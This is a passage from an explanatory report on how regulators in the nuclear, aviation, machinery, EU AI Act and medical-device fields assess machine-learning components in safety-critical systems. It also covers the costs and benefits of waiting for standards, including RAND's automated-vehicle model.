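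| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Safety case for the whole product | None mentioned by the National Academies | Evidence and reasoning for each claim |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft; target 31 December 2026 | Objectives for data, training and verification | No general figure presented; thresholds follow from the system's requirements | Measured performance plus completed objectives, up to level C only |

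None of these documents gives a failure rate that every learned component must achieve. The right figure depends on what the component does and what protects people if it fails, so the lack of a single figure is not in itself a defect. IEC 61508 doesn't give one figure for all software either, but it sets out accepted methods for each SIL. The AI documents have no equivalent list that would let an assessor conclude that a neural network has reached SIL 2 or SIL 3.

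### A safety case for the press camera

Several of these documents depend on a safety case or assurance argument. Researchers at the University of York developed Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method for building one. It applies to supervised learning, the kind used for the press camera. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) summarises AMLAS and adapts it to systems that learn by trial and error.

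AMLAS has six stages. Each provides a template for part of the argument, and the developers fill in the template with their evidence. For the press camera, the stages could go as follows.

1. **Safety scoping.** The engineers describe the factory, the press and the camera, and decide what the camera must contribute to safety. Suppose people approach the press ten times an hour, and the pressure mat fails to detect one approach in 100,000. If the camera misses fewer than one in 1,000, and the two fail independently, both miss a person less than 10 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ times per hour. This meets the press's target.
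2. **Requirements for the model.** The engineers translate "one approach in 1,000" into terms that the machine-learning team can use. The camera takes 20 pictures a second. If the two-metre distance leaves a quarter of a second to spare, the camera may miss a person in five successive pictures but not in six. The requirement must also list the postures, clothing and lighting it covers.
3. **Data.** The pictures must be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. Relevant pictures come from the same type of camera at the same height. For accuracy, two people might label each picture and a third settle any disagreement. A balanced collection has enough workers without orange vests, and a complete one includes the night shift and fitters kneeling behind the press. The team writes a report to justify these choices.
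4. **Training.** The developers train the network, test it themselves and keep a log of their decisions.
5. **Verification.** A separate team tests the finished network against the requirements, using data that the developers have not seen. If it fails, the developers return to an earlier stage, perhaps to collect more pictures.
6. **Deployment.** The engineers install the network on the press, try it in realistic situations and record its errors. They check that the whole system still meets the safety requirements from the first stage.

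The verification team needs about 3,000 approaches without a miss to support the camera's figure with 95 per cent confidence. One press could provide these in less than two weeks of continuous operation. Without the mat, the camera would have to miss no more than one approach in 100 million, and the team would need 300 million approaches, which would take the same 30 million hours as before. The mat makes the safety case feasible by greatly reducing how reliable the camera has to be.

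The argument is clear enough for an assessor to see where it is weakest. Suppose one approach in 100 comes from the side, where there is no mat. Then the camera is the only protection on one approach every ten hours. If it misses one person in 1,000, it lets someone through once in 10,000 hours, a thousand times more often than the target allows. The press would be unsafe even if every later stage were perfect, because the mistake is in the first stage. AMLAS assumes the system's safety requirements are correct and leaves the evidence for them to the rest of the safety case.

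The third stage has a similar weakness. The 3,000 approaches support the claim only if they resemble future ones, and the main reason to believe they do is the report justifying the data. If nobody thought of fitters who kneel, the report won't include them. The National Academies committee notes that a learned component depends on its training data varying in all the ways that future surprises will, and that nobody can check this before the system is in use.

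A completed AMLAS argument also doesn't show how demanding the target was. In Imrie and colleagues' example, a simulated delivery vehicle has to reach its destination at least 60 per cent of the time. The method would be the same for a target of 99.9999 per cent, though showing that the vehicle met it would take vastly more evidence.

### What waiting would bring

In 2025, the National Academies committee found that guidance on machine learning in safety-critical systems had progressed, but that new standards, regulations and testing methods were still needed. It also thought manufacturers should have to show that a system is safe enough before it is widely used, instead of leaving investigators to assess its safety after an accident. But the committee found a problem with the technology too, so its findings do not simply support waiting for standards. Current learned components fall short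 of safety-critical standards because their training gives little weight to rare events, and they would fail a new standard that kept the existing targets. The committee concluded that developers must redesign the components to keep a verified level of accuracy in all the conditions they are meant for.

In 2024, three nuclear regulators (the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC) found it hard to trust an AI component with a safety function at any level of integrity, because no method exists to quantify its failure probability. They said the architecture around the component may have to provide the integrity instead. They also thought AI-specific nuclear standards were unlikely to be ready soon.

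The claim that no such method exists is too strong if taken literally, because statistical testing can support modest targets, as the 3,000 approaches do for the camera. But it is a fair summary for the strict targets common in nuclear safety and for conditions that nobody can sample properly.

A committee can't solve this by writing a standard. It can require developers to show a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, but if nobody knows how to show that for a camera, the requirement amounts to a ban. Or it can leave the number out and require a reasoned argument, as ISO did for road vehicles. The assessor then has to decide whether the argument is good enough, which is the decision the regulator hoped to settle with the standard.

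Regulators would still gain much from finished standards. Two companies selling press cameras would submit the same documents in the same terms, so an assessor could compare them. Both would have to keep test data away from their developers and report how the cameras performed after installation. Small companies would know what to prepare. After an accident, a court or an insurer could ask whether the manufacturer had taken the same steps as its competitors, which would make liability more predictable. A standard could also require a conventional safeguard such as the mat, which would make the press safer without anyone having to measure the camera's failure rate.

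Work on standards may also lead to better measurements. The aviation committee's gap analysis listed problems for researchers to solve. The National Academies committee proposes test methods that a standard could adopt once they are ready. One is a driving test for self-driving cars. A United Nations regulation on automatic lane-keeping already contains fixed scenarios that a car must pass. Because test tracks can't reproduce every condition, the National Academies committee also wants accurate simulations, known as digital twins, of each system and its surroundings. Independent experts would keep changing the scenarios so that developers couldn't design their systems to pass particular ones.

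These methods would make tests harder to game and more representative. They would not reduce the 30 million hours unless engineers could also show that the simulations reproduce the rare situations in which the camera fails. A regulator who waits for a measuring method is therefore waiting for research whose completion date no committee can set.

### Whether a good process can replace measurement

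A strong reply to this argument is that regulators already accept a careful development process in place of a measured failure rate for conventional software. According to ISO/IEC, safety standards originally dealt with random hardware failures, and their focus shifted to systematic ones as software took over more safety functions. By the same reasoning, a careful process for data and training might be good enough for neural networks.

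The reply shows that a regulator who demands a measured failure rate from AI but not from other software applies a double standard. But regulators had two reasons to accept evidence about the development process instead of a measured failure rate, and both are weaker for learned components.

One reason is that other people can inspect each step for mistakes, such as a line of code with the wrong pressure limit. If the developers of the press camera document every picture and training run, a reviewer may well find gaps in the data, but can't find faults by reading the weights.

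D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks from different seeds. They could have submitted identical paperwork for each network, apart from the seed, but the networks differed in how accurately they classified damaged pictures. Conventional programmers who follow the same process also produce programs with different faults, as happened with the 27 versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A reviewer can look for faults in those programs by reading them, but can distinguish the networks only by testing them further.

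The other reason is that aircraft with software developed under the aviation standards have flown for decades. Their record gives regulators some grounds to believe that the process works, though it doesn't prove that any given program meets the 10⁻⁹ target. No AI development process has a comparable record. Waymo's crash figures are encouraging, but they come from one company using its own methods, so they can't show that another company would get the same results by following PAS 8800.

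This second weakness could shrink over time. If many manufacturers followed the same standard and reported their failures in the same way, regulators could learn whether products developed under it fail less often. SAE International and EUROCAE describe their draft as an incremental and cautious approach, and the restriction to level C would let the industry gain experience where a failure can't be catastrophic. Experience at level C would not by itself justify moving to level A, because the rarest failures might never occur during that period.

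Regulators can't collect that experience if they keep every learned component out of use until they have it. They can get part of it from trials in which a conventional device still protects people, as the mat does at the press, provided companies must report every miss.

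## How regulators have acted before the standards were finished

Regulators have had to make some decisions about AI before the standards committees finish. Companies want to use AI to read X-rays of welds in nuclear plants, to advise pilots, and to keep improving medical programs after approval. In these fields, a company normally needs a regulator's acceptance before it can use its product. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, also covers many products that need no approval, and legislators postponed the law's duties.

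### Filling the gaps in existing nuclear standards

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC recommend that the company with the control-room adviser start with existing standards. The company picks the ones that best suit its system, then does a gap analysis, looking for every point where those standards can't be applied because part of the system is learned. For each gap, it proposes a way to manage the remaining risk, such as another AI technique that gives some confidence about how the adviser fails, or a conventional system that existing standards fully cover.

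The regulators list dozens of standards that might apply. For the adviser, a gap analysis could begin like this:

| Question | Existing standard | What still works | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the function matter? | IEC 61226, on ranking functions by importance to safety | Engineers can rank the adviser by the harm that wrong advice could cause | The harm depends on how often operators follow wrong advice |
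| Is the software sound? | IEC 60880 for the most important functions, IEC 62138 for lesser ones | Engineers can check the ordinary code that collects plant data and displays the advice | Nobody can trace a requirement to the weights |
| Who does what? | IEC 61839, on dividing control-room tasks | The company can write down which decisions stay with people | Operators can't easily tell when the adviser is faulty |
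| Does the control room work as a whole? | IEC 61771, on verifying and validating its design | Operators can try the adviser in simulated incidents | The trials may not include the incidents in which it fails |

Reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits of conventional equipment, so they usually notice when a circuit misbehaves. They have no such knowledge of a neural network, so they may not notice its faults. The company could display the relevant instrument readings beside each recommendation and add a conventional device that blocks any valve movement outside fixed limits.

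A gap analysis identifies missing evidence but doesn't produce it. If no conventional system can catch the adviser's dangerous errors in an emergency, that gap remains, and the regulators accept that some uses of AI would be very hard to justify. They also want engineers to choose the simplest technology that does the job, so the analysis may show that the plant should not use AI at all. Their paper is not formal guidance, and each of the three regulators can refuse a use of AI that another has accepted.

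### What the British sandbox examined

Between September 2025 and March 2026, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) worked through real AI proposals with the companies behind them, in a project it called a regulatory sandbox. More than 20 people from ten organisations met in workshops and drafted parts of mock safety cases, but no AI ran in a plant. Each safety case had to support three claims: that the requirements were defined well enough, that the system met them at the start, and that it would continue to meet them.

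The proposals described in ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (April 2026) each used supervised learning for a single task, and the networks would stop learning before use. This is the easiest kind of AI to assess, because a person can check whether a marked defect in an X-ray is real much more easily than they can check a general-purpose model.

**Weld inspection.** Radiographers examine X-ray films of welds for pores and other defects that could let radioactive material leak. Under the proposal, one network would separate clear films from films with defects, and another would decide which defects needed action. A radiographer would review every film with a defect that needed action, but only a sample of the cleared ones. The companies estimated that this would save about £20 million on a typical new power station.

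The AI is meant to detect at least 90 per cent of actionable defects, demonstrated with 95 per cent confidence, which is the industry's current standard. Testers could demonstrate this with 29 defective welds if the AI found every defect, because a program that detects only 90 per cent would find all 29 less than 5 per cent of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). But manufacturers make so few bad welds that suitable films are scarce, and ONR suggests considering artificial examples or films from other applications. Testers would then have to show that these resemble the plant's own welds. The developers had also trained and tested the networks only on films with defects, so their tests could not measure how often the AI would reject a good weld.

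The human check catches few of the defects that the AI misses. Suppose 100 of 10,000 welds have actionable defects. An AI that just meets the target misses ten, as would a radiographer who just met the same standard. If the radiographer re-examines 5 per cent of the cleared films, the sample will contain on average only half a missed defect. If a new X-ray machine cuts the AI's detection rate to 70 per cent, the AI will miss 30 defects. The sample will then contain 1.5 of them on average, with a 21 per cent chance of containing none. If the radiographer read every film and made errors independently of an AI that just met the target, only about one of the 100 defects would get past both, but most of the labour saving would disappear.

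At nuclear sites, workers separate intermediate-level radioactive waste from low-level waste, which is cheaper to store. They inspect the waste carefully and measure its gamma radiation, and this method has produced no wrongly classified consignments. The developers of an autonomous sorting system want to keep that record while sorting faster, but their network currently detects about 80 per cent of the items it should. Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority has estimated that autonomous sorting could save more than £400 million.

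A conventional gamma detector would check the items the network identified. If it measured only those items, it would catch the network's false alarms but not its misses, and one item in five would go into the wrong stream. To catch the misses, it would also have to measure everything the network passed over. Whether 80 per cent is good enough therefore depends on where the engineers put the detector.

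Another network would analyze video of falling drops of radioactive sludge to estimate how runny it was, then recommend how far to fill a storage container to an operator, who would make the final decision. The provisional target was to assess at least two drops correctly in every set of three, but the developers had not yet collected any training data.

### What the sandbox could justify

ONR found no fundamental reason why these proposals would be incompatible with existing nuclear regulation, but it gave nobody permission to use them. The finding is not a formal regulatory position, and a separate team will judge any application. Whether the systems can meet safety and environmental requirements depends on their detailed design.

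The easiest parts to justify were those in which the AI mattered least. In some proposals, other steps in the work partly made up for the AI's failures, so safety depended less on it. Comparing the AI with existing methods was harder because there was little real-world data. ONR also wanted developers to decide in advance which changes to a network would need complete revalidation and which only a few new tests.

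ONR recommends strict controls for the early months of operation, which the company can relax as it learns how often the AI is wrong. At the waste site, workers could recheck every item at first and count the AI's errors. The company would have to design the site so that it could change those checks later.

When ONR announced the report, it went further than the report itself and claimed the project had demonstrated that companies could safely pursue a wider range of AI uses under existing regulation. Workshops on unbuilt or unfinished systems can't demonstrate that. They can show that the law doesn't prevent these uses, which is a smaller result but useful to companies deciding whether to spend money on a design.

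Other countries' regulators are running similar exercises. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes one in which an international group drew up a mock safety case for AI that monitors a nuclear plant in real time.

### A route map that puts the control room last

ONR also commissioned a plan for the years ahead. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) judges that AI standards are not yet mature enough to provide a solid basis for assessment. It proposes that the industry begin with simple, less critical systems and use the experience to assess harder ones:

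1. AI that poses minimal safety risk, such as software that predicts which parts need maintenance.
2. AI with a safety-related task whose failures the rest of the system can contain, such as an automatic shutdown signal with a conventional backup.
3. AI whose failures are hard to detect but have tolerable consequences, for instance because the plant can go to a safe state.
4. AI with a safety-critical task, under tight constraints and only if the company can show that using it reduces risk as far as reasonably practicable.

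Adelard's grading also considers whether anyone would notice a failure. If an AI has only a minor effect on safety functions, Adelard rates the risk of detectable failures as low and the risk of undetectable ones, such as plausible wrong answers, as medium. It leaves out how often failures occur, because this may be too hard to determine for a learned component.

For the fourth group, Adelard wants research into whether AI constrained strictly enough to be acceptable would still have any advantage over conventional equipment.

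The plan has three overlapping phases. In the first one to two years, researchers would identify the gaps. Within one to five years, ONR would update its principles and accept the first AI components for tasks that need only low reliability. More critical systems, including AI in control rooms, would become justifiable in three to ten years, so the company with the control-room adviser might wait a decade. These dates could slip, since Adelard says they depend on the industry's appetite for AI and the pace of research. Adelard drew up the original route map in 2021, and in 2026 it placed the industry early in the first phase.

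### Aviation: approval case by case

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft for the EU, classifies AI by how it shares work with people. At Level 0, the AI only gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision. EASA's recent documents cover the levels above that.

| Level | What the AI does | Example | Concept paper, March 2024 | Rule proposal, November 2025 | Proposed concept paper, June 2026 |
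|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists a person | Suggests airports to a pilot who has to divert | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts while a person oversees it | Changes the route while the pilot watches and can intervene | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Flies a drone that nobody is watching | No | No | Yes |

These levels differ from the software levels A to E in the SAE and EUROCAE draft, which depend on how severe a failure would be. An assistant at EASA's Level 1 could still cause an accident if a pilot followed its bad advice.

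The concept papers are guidance, while the November 2025 proposal is EASA's first step towards rules on AI. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and sets out a general framework, which a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply to particular areas of aviation. EASA planned to take comments for three months, according to AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025), and comments closed in March 2026. The June paper adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules or logic. EASA (2026) took comments on that paper until 12 August.

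Companies can start certification before these rules are final. When an aircraft has a new feature that the ordinary rules do not cover, an aviation authority can write special conditions for that project. EASA was already using its first two concept papers in this way for certification projects. A company still has to satisfy the special conditions before the aircraft can carry passengers.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes the evidence it expects. The company must define the conditions in which the AI will operate, show that its data represent those conditions, test normal and abnormal cases, and plan how to detect deteriorating performance in service. For the diversion assistant, the company would have to show that the data included closed runways and unusual winds, and state what pilots must not use the assistant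 for. EASA does not consider it enough to have a person "in the loop" unless that person's role is realistic, and it would not be realistic to expect a pilot with thirty seconds to choose an airport to check the assistant's reasoning.

The more people rely on an AI system, the more evidence EASA requires. If engineers use AI to write test cases for flight software and independently verify each one in full, the tool may need no qualification of its own. But if they use the test cases unchecked, the company must qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The distinction between guarding a component and trusting it therefore also applies to development tools.

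The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes a similarly gradual approach in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). It wants to start with uses where a failure would do less harm, then apply what it learns to more demanding ones. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in operation and so needs continuing checks. The FAA also intends to rely on industry standards where it can, so delays to the SAE and EUROCAE document affect it too. The roadmap sets a direction but contains no requirements for applicants to meet.

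Both authorities restrict AI at first and allow it project by project. EASA has begun exploring Level 3, but its proposed rules only go up to Level 2.

### The AI Act: duties that waited for standards

Under the AI Act, which became law in 2024, companies that sell high-risk AI systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow human oversight and make the systems accurate and robust. A system is high-risk if it is used for a purpose the Act lists, such as sorting job applications or controlling safety in the supply of gas or electricity. AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, is also high-risk.

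The Act states these duties in general terms, and harmonised standards were meant to supply the detail. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed that date. The duties for the listed uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

The European Commission (2025) responded by proposing the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of a wider programme to lighten the burden of regulation. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would begin a set time after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the final law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for the listed uses would have applied. It postponed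 those duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The delay did not keep any AI off the market. In September 2026, a company could sell software that controls pressure in a gas network without meeting the Act's high-risk duties, even with little or no evidence that the software was safe. The company still had to obey gas safety laws and could be liable for an accident, but it did not yet have to produce the AI-specific evidence.

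The postponement will also affect some systems after 2027. The Act generally applies its high-risk duties to a system already on the market only if someone later makes significant changes to its design. If the gas company sells its software in November 2027 and doesn't change the design, the duties may never apply to that software. This gives companies a reason to sell early and avoid redesigning a product, even when a redesign would make it safer.

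### Sector laws that still applied

Aircraft still needed certification, cars needed type approval and medical devices had to meet the EU's medical-device law. Aircraft are connected to the AI Act less directly than most of these products. EASA describes its November proposal as a response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which it has to turn into aviation rules. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a March draft of the Omnibus, amended the EU's basic aviation regulation along with the AI Act. But EASA could still refuse to certify an unsafe aircraft, regardless of when the AI Act's duties began to apply.

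The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 applied to the press camera, and a new regulation replaces it in January 2027. Devices that detect people in order to protect them are on the Directive's list of products that need special care. A manufacturer can assess such a device itself if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, an independent body must either examine a sample of the device or approve and monitor the manufacturer's quality system.

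This is another way to deal with a missing standard. The manufacturer can no longer certify its own work, but the product can be sold and the duty can take effect before the standard is finished. The independent body still has to judge a neural network, but it can approve the camera for use alongside the mat, though not as the only protection.

No product-safety authority carried out a comparable check on software that sorts job applications. Data-protection and discrimination laws applied, but an employer could start using the software before anyone outside the company had examined it. The postponement therefore mattered most for uses without a strong sector law.

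### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

The FDA had already authorised hundreds of AI devices when it began to address retraining. Normally, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to a device has to submit it to the FDA again. This is slow and expensive for a program that could improve every few months, so the manufacturer may leave a known weakness in place.

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve planned changes to medical devices in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its device. It can then make the changes the plan covers, in the way the plan describes, without a new submission. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends that the plan have three parts.

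Consider a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays and does badly on pictures from one make of scanner.

- The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The manufacturer says that it will retrain the program on pictures from that make of scanner. It can't use the plan to start diagnosing tuberculosis, because that would change what the device is for.
- The modification protocol explains how it will collect data, retrain the program, test it and install the update. It also sets the acceptance criteria before anyone has seen the results. The new version might have to detect at least 90 per cent of pneumonia cases on the new scanner without doing worse on the old ones.
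- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change might affect another.

If the retrained program fails the criteria, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The FDA has approved a procedure and a pass mark without seeing the version that patients will eventually depend on. Retraining makes old test results unreliable, and the plan partly solves this by requiring new results for every version, though it works only as well as the tests in the protocol.

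A badly written pass mark can let performance decline step by step. Suppose the original program detects 92 per cent of cases and each update may be up to one percentage point worse than the version before it. After five updates, the program could detect only 87 per cent without breaking the rule. If the manufacturer has to compare every update with the original, detection cannot fall below 91 per cent. Reusing the same test pictures causes a similar problem, because some updates will pass by luck.

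The FDA also limits how far such changes can spread to other products. An applicant that claims substantial equivalence to an older device with a change plan must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one the manufacturer later altered under the plan.

The scheme makes it easier to update a device but doesn't improve the evidence behind its authorisation. If the FDA cleared the pneumonia program on stored X-rays from two hospitals, tests under the plan can show only that later versions do equally well on similar X-rays. ONR's sandbox also raised the question of which changes need a complete revalidation, but British nuclear regulators have not yet approved such a plan for AI in a safety role.

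### Hazard and legal tradition

The table compares the four regimes as they stood in October 2026.

| Regime | Waits | Restricts | Admits, and on what evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (mainly Britain) | AI in control rooms and other critical roles, for perhaps three to ten years | AI to tasks where other equipment or people limit its failures | Single applications, on a safety case that fills the gaps in existing standards | No fundamental legal obstacle in the sandbox; few AI systems in operation |
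| Aviation (EU and US) | General rules for advanced automation | Early projects mainly to assisting people or working under their oversight | Single projects, on special conditions and evidence about data, tests and human roles | Certification projects under way; EU rules still in draft |
| EU AI Act | The high-risk duties, until December 2027 and August 2028 | Nothing further because standards are missing; sector laws keep their own limits | Most systems, without the Act's high-risk evidence | AI stays on sale and companies have longer to prepare |
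| Medical devices (US) | Changes outside an approved plan, until the FDA has reviewed them | Each device to its stated medical use | Devices, mostly by comparison with older ones; updates, on tests agreed in advance | More than a thousand devices cleared, very few of them tested on patient outcomes |

Regulators' approaches differ partly because the hazards differ. A reactor accident or an airliner crash can kill many people at once, so regulators can't wait for failures to reveal flaws in the evidence. A diagnostic program usually affects one patient at a time, and a doctor often looks at the same image. This makes it easier for regulators to accept weaker evidence at the start, although a fault in a widely used program can harm many patients before anyone notices the pattern.

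Hazard also explains why nuclear regulators with different legal systems gave the same advice. British safety law mostly sets goals and leaves companies to show how they will meet them. American nuclear regulation relies more on prescriptive rules, which specify in detail what companies must do. Yet British, American and Canadian regulators all recommended existing standards, simple technology and conventional protection around the AI.

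The AI Act's postponement is harder to explain by hazard, because it covered both gas-network safety and the sorting of job applications, which can do very different kinds of harm. Legislators had written general duties, relied on harmonised standards to make them precise, and fixed a starting date before those standards existed. When the standards were late, legislators could either keep the date and leave companies uncertain or move it for everyone.

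ONR argues that goal-setting law accommodates AI better than rules-based systems, in which legislation, standards and guidance need time to mature. The argument is partly convincing, because a British nuclear company can propose new kinds of evidence without asking Parliament to change a rule, while the FDA went to Congress for clear authority over change plans. But ONR was assessing its own system, in a project set up to accelerate AI, and it did not test the same proposals under another country's rules.

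Goal-setting law also leaves more to judgement. When no standard defines what is enough, the company has to argue that its system is safe enough, and the regulator has to decide whether to believe it. ONR found that the skills needed to question an AI supplier were scarce in the nuclear industry. The site operator remains legally responsible, so ONR expects it to understand how the AI can fail, even if a contractor built the AI and regards the training data as a trade secret.

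Prescriptive systems also have ways around a missing rule, such as aviation's special conditions and the FDA's change plans. The FDA has allowed far more AI under its detailed procedures than ONR has under its flexible ones. The legal tradition mostly determines how a company asks for an exception and who must judge the evidence. How much AI a regulator allows depends more on the consequences of failure and on whether the product needs approval before use.

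## What waiting costs and what it protects

A regulator who keeps an AI system out of use prevents the injuries it would cause but allows those it would have prevented. Researchers have tried to compare these harms for automated cars, where waiting could lead to many deaths because human drivers kill so many people.

### RAND's model of delay

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra, who had helped calculate how many test miles automated cars would need, and her RAND colleague David Groves built a model that calculates yearly road deaths with and without these cars. Kalra and Groves (2017) stress in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. Users enter their own assumptions about this, as well as how much people will drive and how safe ordinary cars will become.

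RAND's *The Enemy of Good* uses the model to compare releasing the cars when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. In the long term, waiting did not save more lives under any of the conditions the researchers tried. The results ranged from about equal death tolls to more than half a million additional deaths from waiting.

The researchers ran 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them.

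| | Release when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars do 80% of American driving | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release makes the cars nearly perfect only five years sooner, so most of its advantage must come from people starting to buy them 20 years sooner. A rough calculation supports this. If the cars' share of driving rises in a straight line to 80 per cent and then stays there, early release produces twice as much automated driving by 2070 as waiting does and saves nearly twice as many lives.

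On the same assumption, less than a tenth of that driving takes place before 2035, while the cars are still improving. Even if they were 50 per cent more dangerous than human drivers throughout those 15 years, they would cause about 42,000 extra deaths at the 2016 death rate, and early release would still lead to far fewer deaths by 2070 than waiting. The result depends much less on how safe the first cars are than on the assumptions that later cars become nearly perfect and that people keep buying them.

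Kalra herself doubted the second assumption. She warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life, and thought the right time for release was probably somewhere between the two policies. Suppose that only early release risks a backlash, and that a backlash would keep automated cars off the roads until after 2070. Early release would then save more lives on average than waiting only if the chance of a backlash were below 47 per cent. At 47 per cent, it would save an average of about 580,000 lives (53 per cent of 1.1 million), the same as waiting.

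While Kalra worked on the RAND report, her spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles. RAND says that neither he nor his employers influenced the report.

### What the model leaves out

Koopman and Wagner (2020) object in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that RAND assumed everyone would know exactly how safe the cars were on the day of release. RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted way to determine this. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing even a 10 per cent improvement would take more than 11 billion miles of driving. A regulator can't enforce a rule that allows cars on sale once they are 10 per cent safer if nobody can tell when they are.

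Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer that builds simulations from 100 million miles of recorded driving. A danger that arises on average once in 100 million miles has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in those records. If there are 50 such dangers, about 18 will be missing, and one of those 18 will arise every 5 or 6 million miles. The developer may therefore honestly but wrongly believe that the car is safe.

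A small safety advantage per mile can also disappear if people travel more. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that robotaxis may attract passengers from buses and trains, which are far safer than cars. If automated cars are 10 per cent safer per mile but road travel rises by 15 per cent, deaths go up by 3.5 per cent. RAND's model lets users enter a change in demand for travel, so this criticism applies to particular scenarios more than to the model.

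### How the assumptions have fared

In 2020, the American public could ride in driverless taxis in Phoenix but could not buy a driverless car. According to Changing Lanes' *Contra Pueyo on Robotaxis*, Waymo began testing there without safety drivers in 2017 but reached parts of San Francisco only in late 2023. Many others shared RAND's optimism. Reason Foundation's *Recalibrating expectations for the true potential of automated vehicles* mentions an engineer who compiled a timeline of companies' promises about automated cars and the dates they missed.

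Waymo's cars improved a great deal without millions of them on the road, which also counts against RAND's assumption about learning. In the IIHS comparison, they had about two-thirds fewer reportable crashes than human drivers while covering roughly one mile for every 4,400 that people drove in the same areas. RAND's report says waiting could match early release only if self-driving cars improved rapidly without widespread deployment, and calls this implausible.

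This is evidence for releasing such cars gradually, not for keeping them off the road altogether, because Waymo improved its cars while carrying passengers in a few cities. Neither of RAND's two policies represents a gradual release.

The feared backlash has so far been limited. After the Cruise collision, California suspended that company's permits, but Waymo continued to expand.

### A decision with numbers

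RAND's comparison starts with cars that are known to be safer than human drivers. Regulators usually have to decide without knowing this. Suppose a system prevents 100 injuries a year if it is sound and causes 400 a year if it is unsound, and the regulator believes it is sound with probability p. On average, a year of use prevents

100p − 400(1 − p) = 500p − 400

injuries. This is positive only if p is greater than 0.8, so release beats waiting only if the regulator is more than 80 per cent sure that the system is sound. At 70 per cent, release would cause 50 more injuries a year than it prevented, on average.

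Suppose monitoring reveals that the system is unsound and the regulator withdraws it after three months. It then causes 100 injuries instead of 400, and the average becomes 100p − 100(1 − p). Releasing the system now is better than waiting if p is above 50 per cent.

A restricted version might prevent 30 injuries a year and harm no one. The press camera is an example when it only slows the press and the mat still stops it. Full release without monitoring is better only if it prevents more than 30 injuries a year on average, which requires p to be above 86 per cent. A regulator who is 83 per cent sure should therefore prefer full release to waiting, but the restricted version to both.

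A long wait strengthens the case for monitored release. If a standard that would settle the question is four years away, a sound system prevents 400 injuries in that time, while an unsound one causes only 100 before it is withdrawn, so the threshold falls to 20 per cent. Without monitoring, the threshold stays at 80 per cent however long the wait, because an unsound system keeps injuring people throughout.

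These lower thresholds assume that monitoring will detect the fault. Suppose the unsound system causes one accident every ten years on average, and each accident injures 4,000 people. The average is still 400 injuries a year, but there is a 97.5 per cent chance that the first three months will pass without an accident. If the regulator withdraws the system only after an accident, the expected harm in the first year is about 381 injuries, only slightly below the 400 expected without monitoring.

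| Comparison over one year | Full release wins if p is above |
|---|---|
| Release without monitoring, against waiting | 80% |
| Release with withdrawal after three months, against waiting | 50% |
| The same, but monitoring finds only half of unsound systems | 71% |
| Release with withdrawal after the first accident, when accidents are large and rare, against waiting | 79% |
| Release without monitoring, against the restricted version | 86% |
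| Release with withdrawal after three months, against the restricted version | 65% |

The regulator also has to estimate p, and for a learned component two experts may reasonably disagree about whether it is 60 or 90 per cent. The calculation can't settle who is right, but it shows that their disagreement affects the decision only when there is no reliable monitoring. With reliable monitoring, both experts would choose release over waiting.

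### Learning before use or through use

Economists have built more general models of the same choice. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but carries risks that society learns about over time. They find that adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

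Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* explains two economists' reasoning for slower adoption. Changing course is easier before many industries depend on the technology. Companies also bear only part of the cost of misuse, so they adopt AI faster than is best for society. One remedy the economists suggest is a tax combined with rules that at first limit the technology to low-risk sectors.

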